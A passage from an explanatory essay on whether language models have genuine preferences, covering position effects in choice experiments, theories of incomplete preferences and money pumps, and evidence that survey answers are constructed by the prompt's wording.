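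| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet is newer and larger than the other three, so the pattern isn't limited to small models from 2024. The 600-call test for hidden preferences covered only the older models.

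The shift is some evidence against the idea that each model has one learned way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o-mini would have to express it by choosing the first position when both colours are good and the second when both are bad. That is possible, but a bias explains the shift more naturally. For example, a model would behave this way if it accepted the first option when it was good enough and otherwise chose the second.

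Yin and colleagues suggest that a model may compare each option with a standard it learned in training, overrating options above it and underrating those below. They acknowledge that this doesn't easily explain their results with three options. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one of three colours at the third quality level.

### Offering a tie, or time to reason

If a model always chooses the same position because it has no way to answer "no preference", it should give that answer when it can. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests this with language models that judge pairs of texts and can declare a tie. When the two texts were identical, the judges answered "Tie" every time, in both orders. But order affected their verdicts when only one text displayed citations, so a missing tie option is probably not the only cause of order effects. Identical texts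 are also an easy case, because a model can recognise that they are identical without judging their quality.

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) studied what happens when a model gets more room to reason. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas in which two values conflict, and asked for a one-letter answer 20 times with the options in each order. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered "B" in all 40 calls, so its average across the two orders was exactly 50% for each side. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options swapped places, and chose the same side of the dilemma 93% of the time.

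Won and colleagues call a dilemma position-locked if the same letter wins a majority in both orders. Some dilemmas will be locked by chance. In 20 coin tosses, heads and tails each win a majority about 41% of the time, and the rest are ties. A model that answered at random would therefore be locked on 2 × 0.41², or about 34%, of the dilemmas. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 and Opus on 11, both more than chance would easily explain. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on nine, which could be chance.

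These figures came from models that Won and colleagues accessed through command-line programs with little or no room for reasoning. When they called Opus directly, still without reasoning, the locked share fell from 61% to 39%, and with reasoning it fell to 22%. For DeepSeek, it fell from 100% to 22% with direct access and reasoning. Both models then chose one side far more consistently on dilemmas where they had looked neutral.

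This counts against reading the original answers as indifference, since a model's view of a dilemma should not depend on which program sends the question. It doesn't prove that the models had preferences all along, because reasoning may have created them. Won and colleagues decline to treat the answers with reasoning as the models' true values. Reasoning also doesn't always help. When Buchanan and Foster told small models to explain themselves, the models became more sensitive to position.

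### Whether position matters most where the choice switches

Whether position only breaks ties or biases every choice, it should decide mainly close choices. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports this pattern in language models used as judges, whose position bias is strongest when the two answers are similar in quality. In clear choices, a bias would still shift the scores, though too little to change the outcome, while a tie-breaker would have no effect. The nearly constant position term that Buchanan and Foster found in Llama 3.1 70B therefore points to a bias and not just a way of breaking ties. The same may not hold for models such as Gemma 2 9B, whose term varied much more.

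Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest study of where position effects occur, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*. They gave 30 models 960 prompts each, offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum, from $100,000 to $500,000, in ten years. Most of the prompts also stated a time horizon. If the horizon is between one and five years, only the smaller reward arrives in time, so a sensible model should choose it. Both rewards arrive in time if the horizon is ten years or more.

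The first figure in each cell of the table is how often the model chose the later reward. The second is the share of 48 matched prompt pairs in which the choice stayed the same after the options swapped places.

| Stated horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 34%, 31% stable | 0%, 100% stable | 0%, 100% stable |
| 3 months | 8%, 83% stable | 0%, 100% stable | 0%, 100% stable |
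| 6 months | 0%, 100% stable | 0%, 100% stable | 0%, 100% stable |
| 1 year | 47%, 6% stable | 0%, 100% stable | 0%, 100% stable |
| 2 years | 50%, 0% stable | 0%, 100% stable | 1%, 98% stable |
| 5 years | 53%, 6% stable | 0%, 100% stable | 3%, 94% stable |
| 10 years | 100%, 100% stable | 100%, 100% stable | 100%, 100% stable |
| 20 years | 100%, 100% stable | 99%, 98% stable | 95%, 90% stable |
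| 50 years | 100%, 100% stable | 97%, 98% stable | 82%, 73% stable |

The small Qwen model resembles GPT-4o in the car example. It always takes the earlier reward at six months and the later one at ten years, and in between its choice depends almost entirely on position. A model that always takes the first option will automatically average about 50%, so these averages are not separate evidence that it finds the two rewards equally good. The stable choices at six months and ten years are better evidence that the switch happens somewhere between them.

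But position decided the choice whether the horizon was one year or five, and whether the later reward was $100,000 or $500,000. That range is very wide for a model that is indifferent only at the point where it switches from one option to the other. The size of the reward is weak evidence, since the money would arrive too late to count. The horizon is stronger evidence, because a model that is exactly indifferent at one horizon should have a preference at another.

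Position effects were strongest at horizons of one to five years in most model families. Claude Opus 4.7 switched cleanly to the later reward between five and ten years, so any range of horizons where position decides its choice must be narrow or lie between those two. GPT-5.4 was least stable at 50 years, well past its switch. The smaller Claude models Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 also switched to the later reward at ten years, but became very sensitive to order at 20 and 50 years. Distance from the switch does not predict where position matters in these models.

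The same two models leaned strongly towards the second option when the prompt stated no horizon. Haiku chose the later reward 100% of the time when it came second and 23% when it came first. It took the first option in about 11 of 96 prompts, and every time that option was the later, larger reward. This suggests a preference as well as an order effect, although Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe the pattern as pure order bias. If the exceptions were equally likely to favour either reward, all 11 would favour the same one only about once in a thousand times. Sonnet's exceptions favoured the later reward about eight times and the sooner one about three times, too few cases to show a preference.

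## The view that preferences are incomplete and earlier choices fill the gaps

Position decided the small Qwen model's choices over a wide range of horizons, which a preferential gap would explain more easily than exact indifference. If the model has no ranking between the sooner and the later reward, a somewhat longer horizon need not give it one, and something outside its preferences has to settle the choice. This could be the order of the list or an earlier choice in the same conversation, much as a court that finds the law unclear may follow another court's decision. A precedent here is an earlier choice that settles a later one where the chooser's ranking leaves it open.

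Philosophers and economists developed this theory for people, and writers on AI safety later applied it to artificial agents.

### Small improvements that settle nothing

The usual argument for gaps needs three options: x, a slightly better version x+, and something quite different, y. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, uses desserts. A diner tastes a slice of apple pie (x) and a lemon sorbet (y) and finds neither tastier. Then the cook adds whipped cream to the pie (x+). The diner likes the pie better with cream than without, but still does not find it tastier than the sorbet. Stated for preferences, the argument runs:

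1. The diner prefers neither x nor y.
2. The diner prefers x+ to x.
3. The diner does not prefer x+ to y.
4. Anyone who is indifferent between x and y, and prefers x+ to x, must also prefer x+ to y.
5. So the diner is not indifferent between x and y, and has no ranking between them.

Chang traces this form of the argument to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa in 1974, and notes that the statistician Leonard Savage had used related premises twenty years earlier to tell preference from indifference. Hare (2010), in *Take the Sugar*, describes the attitude as insensitive to mild sweetening. Someone may have no preference between x and y, and still have none when x is slightly improved to x+ or y to y+. Hare says the attitude can feel like "tortured ambivalence". A one-letter answer from a language model doesn't show such a feeling, so researchers can detect a gap only from the pattern of choices.

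The improvement has to be small but noticeable. If the diner cannot taste the cream, step 3 proves nothing, and Chang's remedy is to add more cream until the pie is definitely better. Sweetening experiments on language models therefore need to include a direct choice between x+ and x, so that the researcher can check step 2.

Step 4 assumes transitivity. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that someone could instead keep completeness and conclude that transitivity fails. The diner would then be indifferent between pie and sorbet, and between sorbet and pie with cream, yet prefer the pie with cream to the plain pie. This isn't absurd, since a person who cannot feel a difference of 50 grams may find a 1.05 kg parcel as heavy as a 1 kg one and as heavy as a 1.1 kg one, yet notice that the 1.1 kg parcel is heavier than the 1 kg one. The three dessert judgments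 alone don't show whether completeness or transitivity has failed. For language models, there is some independent reason to keep transitivity, because Buchanan and Foster found few violations of it in choices among portfolios, but that is one narrow kind of choice.

### Ignorance, vagueness and parity

Chang argues that people have authority over how things taste to them, so the diner can't be failing to notice that one dessert is tastier or that the two are exactly equal. Where people lack such authority, Chang thinks practical certainty is enough. Someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, and she can be sure enough in the same way that neither option is better.

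Ignorance also fits the choices less well than the judgments. Suppose the diner's best guess is that pie and sorbet are equally tasty, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that adding cream to the pie improves it by 1 point. The chance that the pie is the tastier dessert rises from 50% to 54%, so it makes sense that the diner still won't call it tastier. But the pie with cream is now the better bet, so someone who always took the better bet would choose it every time.

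The philosopher John Broome explained the same cases by vagueness in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). On this view it is neither true nor false that the pie is tastier, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If the pie is improved spoonful by spoonful, from clearly worse than the sorbet to clearly better, no single spoonful makes it better than the sorbet, so the upper edge of the unclear range must be blurred. If the range were one of real incomparability, then at that edge it would be false that the sorbet is better and indeterminate whether the pie is. But Broome holds that if it is false that the sorbet is better, and not false that the pie is, then it must be true that the pie is better. This principle, which other philosophers dispute, rules out a blurred edge around a range of real incomparability. Since the edges plainly are blurred,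 Broome concludes that the whole range is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The Small Improvement Argument*, makes the narrower point that the small improvement argument cannot be used to distinguish incomparability from this kind of vagueness.

Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that two things can be comparable even if neither is better and they are not equal. She calls such things "on a par". For example, Mozart and Michelangelo may be on a par in creativity.

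Much of this dispute does not matter for predicting choices. Incomparability, vagueness and parity all leave the choice between x and y unsettled, and all allow it to remain unsettled after a small improvement to one option. A researcher who sees only whether a model answered "A" or "B" is unlikely to be able to tell which of the three applies.

### Several utility functions at once

Economists usually describe preferences with a utility function, which gives each option one number. A single function cannot leave two options unranked, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. *Unanimity of Two Selves in Decision Making* (2024) quotes this remark in support of its proposal that a decision maker ranks one gamble above another only if an optimistic and a pessimistic assessment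 agree.

The general version uses a whole set of functions U:

$$x \succsim y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(x)\ge u(y)\ \text{for every } u \in U$$

The symbol on the left means "is at least as good as". x is better than y if every function rates x at least as high as y and at least one rates it higher. If some functions rate x higher and others rate y higher, the preferences have a gap because they don't rank the two options.

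Suppose a chooser's preferences combine the values of a homebody and an adventurer, both of whom count $100 as worth one point:

| Option | Homebody | Adventurer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x−: parrot and a $100 vet's bill | 4 | 1 |
| x: parrot | 5 | 2 |
| x+: parrot and $100 | 6 | 3 |
| y: kayak | 2 | 6 |

Both functions rate the parrot with $100 above the parrot alone, so the chooser prefers it. But they rank the parrot and the kayak in opposite orders, and adding $100 to the parrot doesn't change that. It would take $400 with the parrot for the chooser to prefer it to the kayak, or $300 with the kayak for the chooser to prefer that to the parrot. With smaller amounts, the chooser has no ranking. If the chooser were exactly indifferent between the two, any extra money with either one would create a preference.

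Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved when this picture applies to lotteries, with each function's expected value in place of u(x). If preferences are transitive and the set of prizes is compact, as any finite list is, then independence and continuity are enough. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, keeps their ranking. Continuity means that a ranking that holds throughout a series of gradually changing lotteries also holds at the limit. These are close to the standard axioms without completeness. Dubra and colleagues also quote John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of the standard theory, who conceded in 1944 that a person may be unable to rank every pair and mentioned a "many-dimensional" utility without working it out.

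Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, had instead looked for one function that respects every ranking the chooser has. Giving the homebody and the adventurer equal weight produces such a function, which assigns 3.5 to the parrot, 4 to the kayak and 4.5 to the parrot with $100. Someone who maximises it never takes an option that another one beats. But it also ranks the kayak above the parrot and below the parrot with $100. The chooser has neither preference, so nobody could tell from the numbers where the chooser's preferences are incomplete.

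The scores that researchers fit to language models have the same limitation. A Thurstone or Bradley–Terry fit gives every outcome a number whether or not the model can rank it against the others, so the high accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues reported is compatible with many gaps. A gap would show up as a particular kind of misfit, in which the model reliably picks x+ over x but splits evenly both on x against y and on x+ against y. Such triples could be common among close pairs and barely affect the overall accuracy. (Statistical mixtures of several rankings, fitted to models' choices, are one way to look for them.)

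Dubra and colleagues mention groups as a natural source of incomplete preferences, since the members of a coalition may disagree. A language model learned from the writing of many people who disagree, so a set of utility functions could plausibly describe its preferences. But training could equally well have averaged those people's preferences into one function.

### What decides inside a gap

The standard rule for incomplete preferences allows choosing any option, provided that no other available option is preferred to it. Both the parrot and the kayak meet this condition, so a chooser who always takes whichever comes first will take the parrot in one order and the kayak in the other without violating any preference. *Nudges and Incomplete Preferences* (Raskoff, 2022) discusses this in connection with nudges, which are small changes in how options appear that predictably affect what people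 choose, such as putting healthy food where cafeteria customers will notice it.

This view suggests that position effects should occur when the standards for comparing options conflict, but not when one option is better by every standard, even if only slightly. If the model instead has a single complete ranking and a bias towards the first option, position effects should depend only on how much better one option is than the other. A strong enough bias would make the model choose the parrot over the parrot with $100 when the parrot alone is listed first.

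Some of the evidence for one ranking fits incomplete preferences just as well. In the open-weight models Buchanan and Foster tested, position never decided a choice when one portfolio was better on both return and risk, but sometimes did when neither was. Gaps in the models' preferences would produce this pattern, but so would a constant pull toward one position, if the portfolios that were better on both counts were better by a wide margin. The position term in Llama 3.1 70B is nearly constant, which favours the second explanation, at least for that model. A much sharper test would use pairs in which one portfolio is only slightly better on both counts.

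A third option may also influence the choice between two unranked options. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, studies a decision maker who picks an option if nothing on the menu beats it and it beats at least one other option there. If the menu also includes a plainly worse parrot, the decision maker picks the better parrot over the kayak. This rule explains a well-known effect in shoppers, but not the effect Buchanan and Foster found. The odds moved in their study even though the third portfolio was worse than both of the others and so gave neither this kind of advantage.

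One definition of preference makes every order effect a sign of incompleteness. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, count someone as preferring a to b only if the attraction to a stays the same over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. They grant that random wavering alone would not be a strong reason to give up completeness, since a complete ranking plus noise would describe it adequately, and they base their case on systematic shifts. The definition is reasonable for deciding which preferences to rely on, but it is too broad to explain order effects. Llama 3.3 70B strongly favours the first work task, so by this definition it would have incomplete preferences about most pairs of tasks even if it also had a strong underlying ranking. The theory has content only if "incomplete" means that no such ranking exists.

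A language model's scores for "A" and "B" in any one prompt are comparable, so a gap in its preferences would have to lie in how those scores change from prompt to prompt, with the order of the list, the history of the conversation and small improvements to the options. One might object that a computer program cannot have gaps, because everything in it is a number. Kangyu Wang (2025) argues something close to this in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, for agents that maximise a weighted sum of objectives, such as the planning software of a self-driving car. The weights combine safety, comfort and progress into one total, and totals can always be compared. Wang does not extend the argument directly to language models, which can weigh several objectives and then answer that the choice is hard.

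### The money pump and the rule against it

An agent with gaps in its preferences seems to be at risk of losing money. Suppose it holds the parrot and $100, and a trader offers the kayak for both. The agent doesn't rank the kayak against the parrot plus $100, so it may accept. The trader then offers the parrot alone for the kayak. The agent has no ranking here either, so it may accept again and end up with the parrot it started with and $100 less.

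*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) examines whether money-pump arguments show that rational preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility. In such an argument, an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face. Some people in AI safety have used the same reasoning to argue that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximised a single utility function, since otherwise they would keep losing things they value.

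Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, answers that this pump, unlike the stamp collector's, never forces the agent to trade. The collector prefers the new stamp at every exchange, whereas the agent with the parrot has no preference for either swap and could refuse both. To avoid the loss, it only needs a policy of never choosing an option that it ranks below one it turned down earlier. Having turned down the parrot with $100, it must then refuse the parrot alone and keep the kayak.

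Thornley shows that the policy never makes the agent act against its own preferences, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it knows what is coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent can take a now or move on to a choice between b and c. It will move on only if at least one of b and c is not worse than a, because otherwise it would foresee the loss and take a. Now suppose the policy rules out b because b is worse than a, leaving only c, although the agent prefers b to c. By transitivity, c is also worse than a, so the agent would have taken a and never faced this choice.

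This proof depends on the agent foreseeing its later choices. An agent that chooses the kayak over the parrot with $100, and then unexpectedly loses the kayak, may have to choose between the parrot and the parrot with a vet's bill. It ranks both below the parrot with $100, which it turned down, so the policy forbids both. A language model in a conversation usually can't foresee its later choices, because it doesn't know the next question.

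A more cautious rule also prevents the money pump. The economist Michael Mandler has defended status quo maintenance, in which a person keeps what she has unless the alternative ranks higher. *Why Not Subagents?* describes an agent made of several parts, each with its own ranking and a veto over every trade, which similarly keeps its current holding unless all the parts prefer the new one. Such an agent never trades the parrot with $100 for the kayak. But it can miss gains. If it holds the parrot alone and could trade it for the kayak, and then the kayak for the parrot with $100, it refuses the first trade and so never gets the $100.

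### Whether the rule gradually completes the preferences

An agent that follows Thornley's policy for long enough will have turned down many options, each of which rules out others. Petersen (2023) asks in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* whether the agent will end up acting as if its preferences were complete, which he calls trammelling. This matters to him because Thornley has proposed building AI systems that have no preference about when they are shut down, and the proposal would fail if they came to act as if they had one.

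Petersen's own rule has the agent compare whole plans. It sets aside plans that are worse than others by its current preferences, and among the rest it avoids any that another of them beat earlier on. He proves that an agent following this rule neither accepts sure losses nor misses sure gains. As to trammelling, his answer depends on what the agent can foresee:

- If it knows which choices are coming, or at least how likely they are, Petersen argues that no gap closes. Every plan that was acceptable at the start was open to it, and it simply carried one out.
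- If choices arrive that it did not foresee, but they involve only options it already knew about, he proves that no gap closes.
- If unforeseen choices bring new options, some gaps can close. An agent that took the kayak over the parrot with $100, and thought that was the end of the matter, must refuse a later offer of the parrot alone.

He also proves a limit for the last case. If the options fall into classes so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but no two from different classes, then no option outranks the best one in each class. Nothing the agent has turned down can therefore rule out any of these best options, and the choice among them stays open however long the agent goes on choosing.

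The limit depends on sorting options this way, which is often impossible. In the example above, the agent can rank the parrot with $500 against both the parrot and the kayak, but it cannot rank the parrot against the kayak, so the three options cannot all belong in one class or be split between classes. The sorting fails whenever a large enough sweetener lets the agent rank two options it could not rank before. Petersen's more basic result still holds, that the choice between options the agent cannot rank stays open when it knows of nothing that outranks either one, but this result covers fewer pairs.

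In the discussion below the essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth objected that the rule only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen replied that choosing an option doesn't show that the others were unacceptable. An agent that takes y from a menu of x, x+ and y may well take x+ from the same menu next time. In the essay, he imagines a mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards one, its destination is predictable, but it could have set off towards the other.

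Wentworth's complaint matters to someone who wants to control what an AI system does, because they care about how the system behaves after the start. The difference is easier to see in a preference test, where each new conversation returns the model to its starting point. If precedent fills the gaps, a model's choices should be consistent within each conversation but differ from one conversation to the next. If the model had a single ranking with noise around it, its choices would also vary within a conversation.

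### Commitments and arbitrary first answers

Chang gives a different account of what people do when their reasons don't settle a choice. They can commit themselves to some feature of an option, such as the intellectual excitement of a career in philosophy, and so give themselves a new reason to choose it. Or they can drift, for example by becoming lawyers because that is the easiest path. Chang considers both responses rational. If the term applies to models at all, a model that takes the first option on the list whenever it has no ranking is drifting.

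Commitment differs from precedent because, according to Chang, it need not depend on past choices and a person can undo it the next moment. It would also affect a model's answers differently. A model that committed itself to companionship when it chose the parrot should later choose a dog over a tent. Thornley's policy doesn't apply to that choice, because the agent hasn't previously turned down either option.

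In a well-known experiment with people, a first answer had still more influence. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked business students whether they would buy various products at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay about $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest numbers about $16. Yet nearly all the students would pay more for the keyboard than for a trackball. In further experiments, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. An arbitrary first price kept influencing their answers, but they sensibly asked for more money when the noise lasted longer.

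These people behaved as if the first question had made them pick one utility function from a set and stick to it. That is stricter than Thornley's policy, which rules out only options worse than something the agent has turned down. In the example of the homebody and the adventurer, picking a function means giving the homebody's values a weight w and the adventurer's 1 − w. The parrot is then worth 2 + 3w and the kayak 6 − 4w, so she prefers the kayak if w is below 4/7. If she draws w at random between 0 and 1, she will choose the kayak 57% of the time. If she has already chosen the parrot with $100 over the kayak, w must be above 3/7, and the chance that she chooses the kayak over the parrot without the money falls to 25%.

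### Telling precedent from repetition

A language model may also repeat an earlier answer simply because it is in the text, but Thornley's policy predicts a different pattern. Suppose a model chooses between x+ and y, then between x and y. If it first chose y, it turned down x+, which is better than x, so the policy forbids x and the model must choose y again. If it first chose x+, it turned down y. Neither x nor y ranks below y, so the policy leaves the second choice as open as it would be without any history. Repetition would instead make y more likely in the first case and x more likely in the second, by about the same amount.

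Log-odds give a simple measure of the difference. Let L₀ be the log-odds of choosing y over x with no earlier choice, L₁ the log-odds after the model chose y over x+, and L₂ the log-odds after it chose x+ over y. The asymmetry is the shift towards y in the first case minus the shift towards x in the second:

$$S=(L_1-L_0)-(L_0-L_2)=L_1+L_2-2L_0$$

If repetition adds c in favour of whatever the model chose before, the two shifts cancel and S is zero. If precedent adds a further p when the policy forbids x, S equals p. For a model that otherwise chooses y half the time, c = 2 and p = 0 give 88% for y in the first case and 12% in the second, while c = 1 and p = 2 give 95% and 27%. Saturation would ruin the measurement because it leaves no room for either shift.

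The comparison has a flaw. The kayak is repeated word for word in the first case, while the parrot with $100 reappears only as the parrot, so plain copying might favour y more strongly and look like precedent. A third history, in which the model chooses y over x− (the parrot with the vet's bill), removes this problem. The kayak is again repeated word for word, but the option the model turned down is now worse than x, so the policy leaves the choice open.

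A settled weight, as in the keyboard experiment, would also produce an asymmetry. Researchers can detect it by re-offering the option that the model turned down. Thornley's policy lets an agent go back from y to x+, since it loses nothing by doing so, while a chooser who has settled on a weight that favours y will choose y again.

| Earlier choice | Next question | Thornley's policy | Settled weight: chooses y | Repetition |
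| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | x or y | open | 57% | no pull |
| y over x+ | x or y | y | 100% | towards y |
| x+ over y | x or y | open | 25% | towards x |
| y over x− | x or y | open | 80% | towards y |
| none | x+ or y | open | 43% | no pull |
| y over x+ | x+ or y | open | 100% | towards y |

"Open" means that the model should choose as it would with no history, by list position or whatever else decides inside the gap. The last row is the least natural as a conversation, because a model may treat a repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong. In every row, the researcher can write the earlier turn herself and give the same model both histories. She then doesn't have to wait for the model to choose y, and she avoids comparing pairs in which y happened to be more attractive.

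Experiments on earlier answers can look for these patterns, but failing to find them would be only weak evidence against gaps in a model's preferences. The policy protects an agent from ending up with less than it could have had, and a model that answers "kayak" gets no kayak. When the next question offers a parrot or a kayak, neither answer makes it lose the $100. Kangyu Wang makes the related point that a language model asked to pick between Lisbon and Barcelona for someone's holiday is not choosing between real-world options. Even when the model carries out a task it chose, it cannot exchange the finished work for something else.

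A researcher can make the question more like a trade by telling the model that it now has the kayak and asking whether it would swap the kayak for the parrot. Status quo maintenance then predicts that the model will refuse whatever it turned down before, so the researcher also needs the histories with x+ and x− here. If the asymmetry appears only with the swap wording, the model is treating the kayak as something it could lose. If it appears with either wording, it more likely comes from a habit of giving consistent answers, which a model could have learned from people's writing without having any gaps in its preferences.

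## The view that the question creates the answer

The explanations so far all assume that a model has some attitude to the options before anyone asks about them, even if that attitude is indifference or has gaps. A sceptic can argue that the model has no attitude to parrots and kayaks until a prompt mentions them. On this view, it then assembles an answer from everything in the prompt, including the order of the options and the choice of words. If a different wording produces a different answer, neither answer is more accurate, because the model had no earlier attitude to report.

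### Where the idea comes from

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic studied how people value bets. In a typical pair, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the riskier one when they valued each bet on its own. Lichtenstein and Slovic explained that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, while people who choose give more weight to the chance of winning.

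If these people had one ranking of the bets, both methods should have produced it. Psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance. Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often construct their preferences as they answer.

In the keyboard experiment, an arbitrary first answer shaped the later ones. But constructing a preference doesn't require an earlier answer, so a language model could do it in a fresh conversation. It would also construct much the same preference each time it received the same prompt. Getting the same answer to a repeated prompt therefore can't refute the sceptic, and neither can consistent choices under one wording, like those Ministral 3 8B made between portfolios.

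A better test is to ask the same thing in different ways. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) proposes that a model's answers should not differ drastically when a question is changed but its meaning is not. Replacing "prefer" with "would rather have" keeps the meaning the same. If the options include a kayak, adding that the model's owner lives beside a lake does not, because it gives the model a reason to choose the kayak. Switching for a new reason is not evidence against a stable preference, but keeping the original choice despite that reason is some evidence for one.

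### Opinions that change with a synonym

Much of the early evidence came from the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found twelve earlier papers that had given the test to language models, ten of which made the models pick one of the four official answers. When Röttger and colleagues removed that requirement, even the most compliant of ten models failed to give a usable answer to about a quarter of the statements, and four never gave one. In 95 of a sample of 100 unusable answers, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion.

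They then restored the instruction and worded the question in ten slightly different ways, asking for the model's "view", "opinion" or "thoughts". GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view. It contradicted itself in this way on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral 7B did so on 14. The temperature was zero, so random sampling is an unlikely cause, and the synonyms don't justify a different answer.

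These results are evidence against stable opinions on those statements, but not on every statement. Some of the two models' answers never changed, and both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political map under every wording. Röttger and colleagues place the models somewhere between having a single stable character and drawing one at random from many possible characters.

Free text produced a more regular difference. When required to take a clear stance in a blog post or on a podcast, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 statements that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice format, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement. If each format produced an unrelated opinion, some switches should have gone the other way. The results fit better with a general lean towards agreement in the multiple-choice format,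 or towards disagreement in essays, which a researcher could model by adding one constant, as with a position term. Writing for an audience is also a different task from answering a multiple-choice question, so the content was only partly the same.

### The case for randomness

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, make the sceptical case with larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They took 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered on a four-point scale, and changed only the direction of the scale and whether the model replied with a number or the words of the answer. All five models' answers shifted significantly, often by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

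The comparison with countries makes the effect sound more dramatic than it is. Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale are 0.33 apart, so moving one step in the same direction on about a third of the questions shifts a model's average by 0.114. That is still a large effect for a change that gives the model no reason to answer differently.

In a second experiment, the models compared job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Khan and colleagues varied the number of points on the rating scale, whether the model rated the letters together or separately, whether it explained itself first, and whether it played a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Each of these changes significantly affected the ratings on at least three of the six cultural dimensions, though ratings on one dimension,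 attitudes to hierarchy, changed little under any of them. Changing the number of scale points keeps the content fixed, but changing the role arguably doesn't, because a career coach may reasonably look for different things in a letter than a hiring manager does.

In their best-known result, Khan and colleagues re-examined the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on the country. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose the middle answer for every pair. They conclude that model outputs are "largely constructed responses to specific elicitation paradigms".

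The result shows that a forced ranking of countries is poor evidence of a firm bias. It doesn't show that the format created the ranking, because "No preference" is a new option, and a model that has learned to say that all lives count equally has an obvious reason to choose it. The same model might still lean slightly one way when it has to choose. Comparing several forced-choice formats would be more informative. The order of the countries should change between formats if the format creates the ranking, and stay mostly the same if the model has a slight underlying preference.

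### Ten ways to alter a survey

Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, separated changes to the question from changes to the answer options. They asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, repeating each version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. Five of the ten changes altered only the wording of the question: three kinds of typing error, a version with five synonyms and a full paraphrase. Four altered what came after the question, by reversing the order of the options, removing "Don't know", adding or removing a middle option, or adding a plea not to refuse. The tenth combined a paraphrase with reversed options.

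The wording changes and reversing the order of the answers keep the content fixed. Adding a middle answer changes what the model can say. The plea gives the model a reason to answer, but no reason to prefer one answer to another.

Larger models were more stable but still sensitive to paraphrases. The table shows how often three of the models gave exactly the same spread of answers as they did to the original question.

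| Change | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.2 1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reversed answers | 50% | 69% | 0% |
| No "Don't know" | 73% | 76% | 11% |
| Middle answer added or removed | 60% | 55% | 3% |
| Plea not to refuse | 82% | 74% | 11% |

This measure is so strict that it treats sampling noise as instability. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and a change of wording has no effect on it, two sets of 25 answers will contain the same counts only about 19% of the time. The small Llama models also gave the most varied answers to identical prompts, so part of their apparent sensitivity to wording is randomness. The larger models' failures are harder to explain this way, because their answers vary less.

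### One flight, two valuations

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest counterpart to the experiment with bets. Six models read a description of a user's tastes and valued flights, apartments and hotel rooms for that user. In one question, they estimated the most the user would pay for a single item. In the other, they saw two items with prices and estimated how far the second price would have to change for the user to find both offers equally good.

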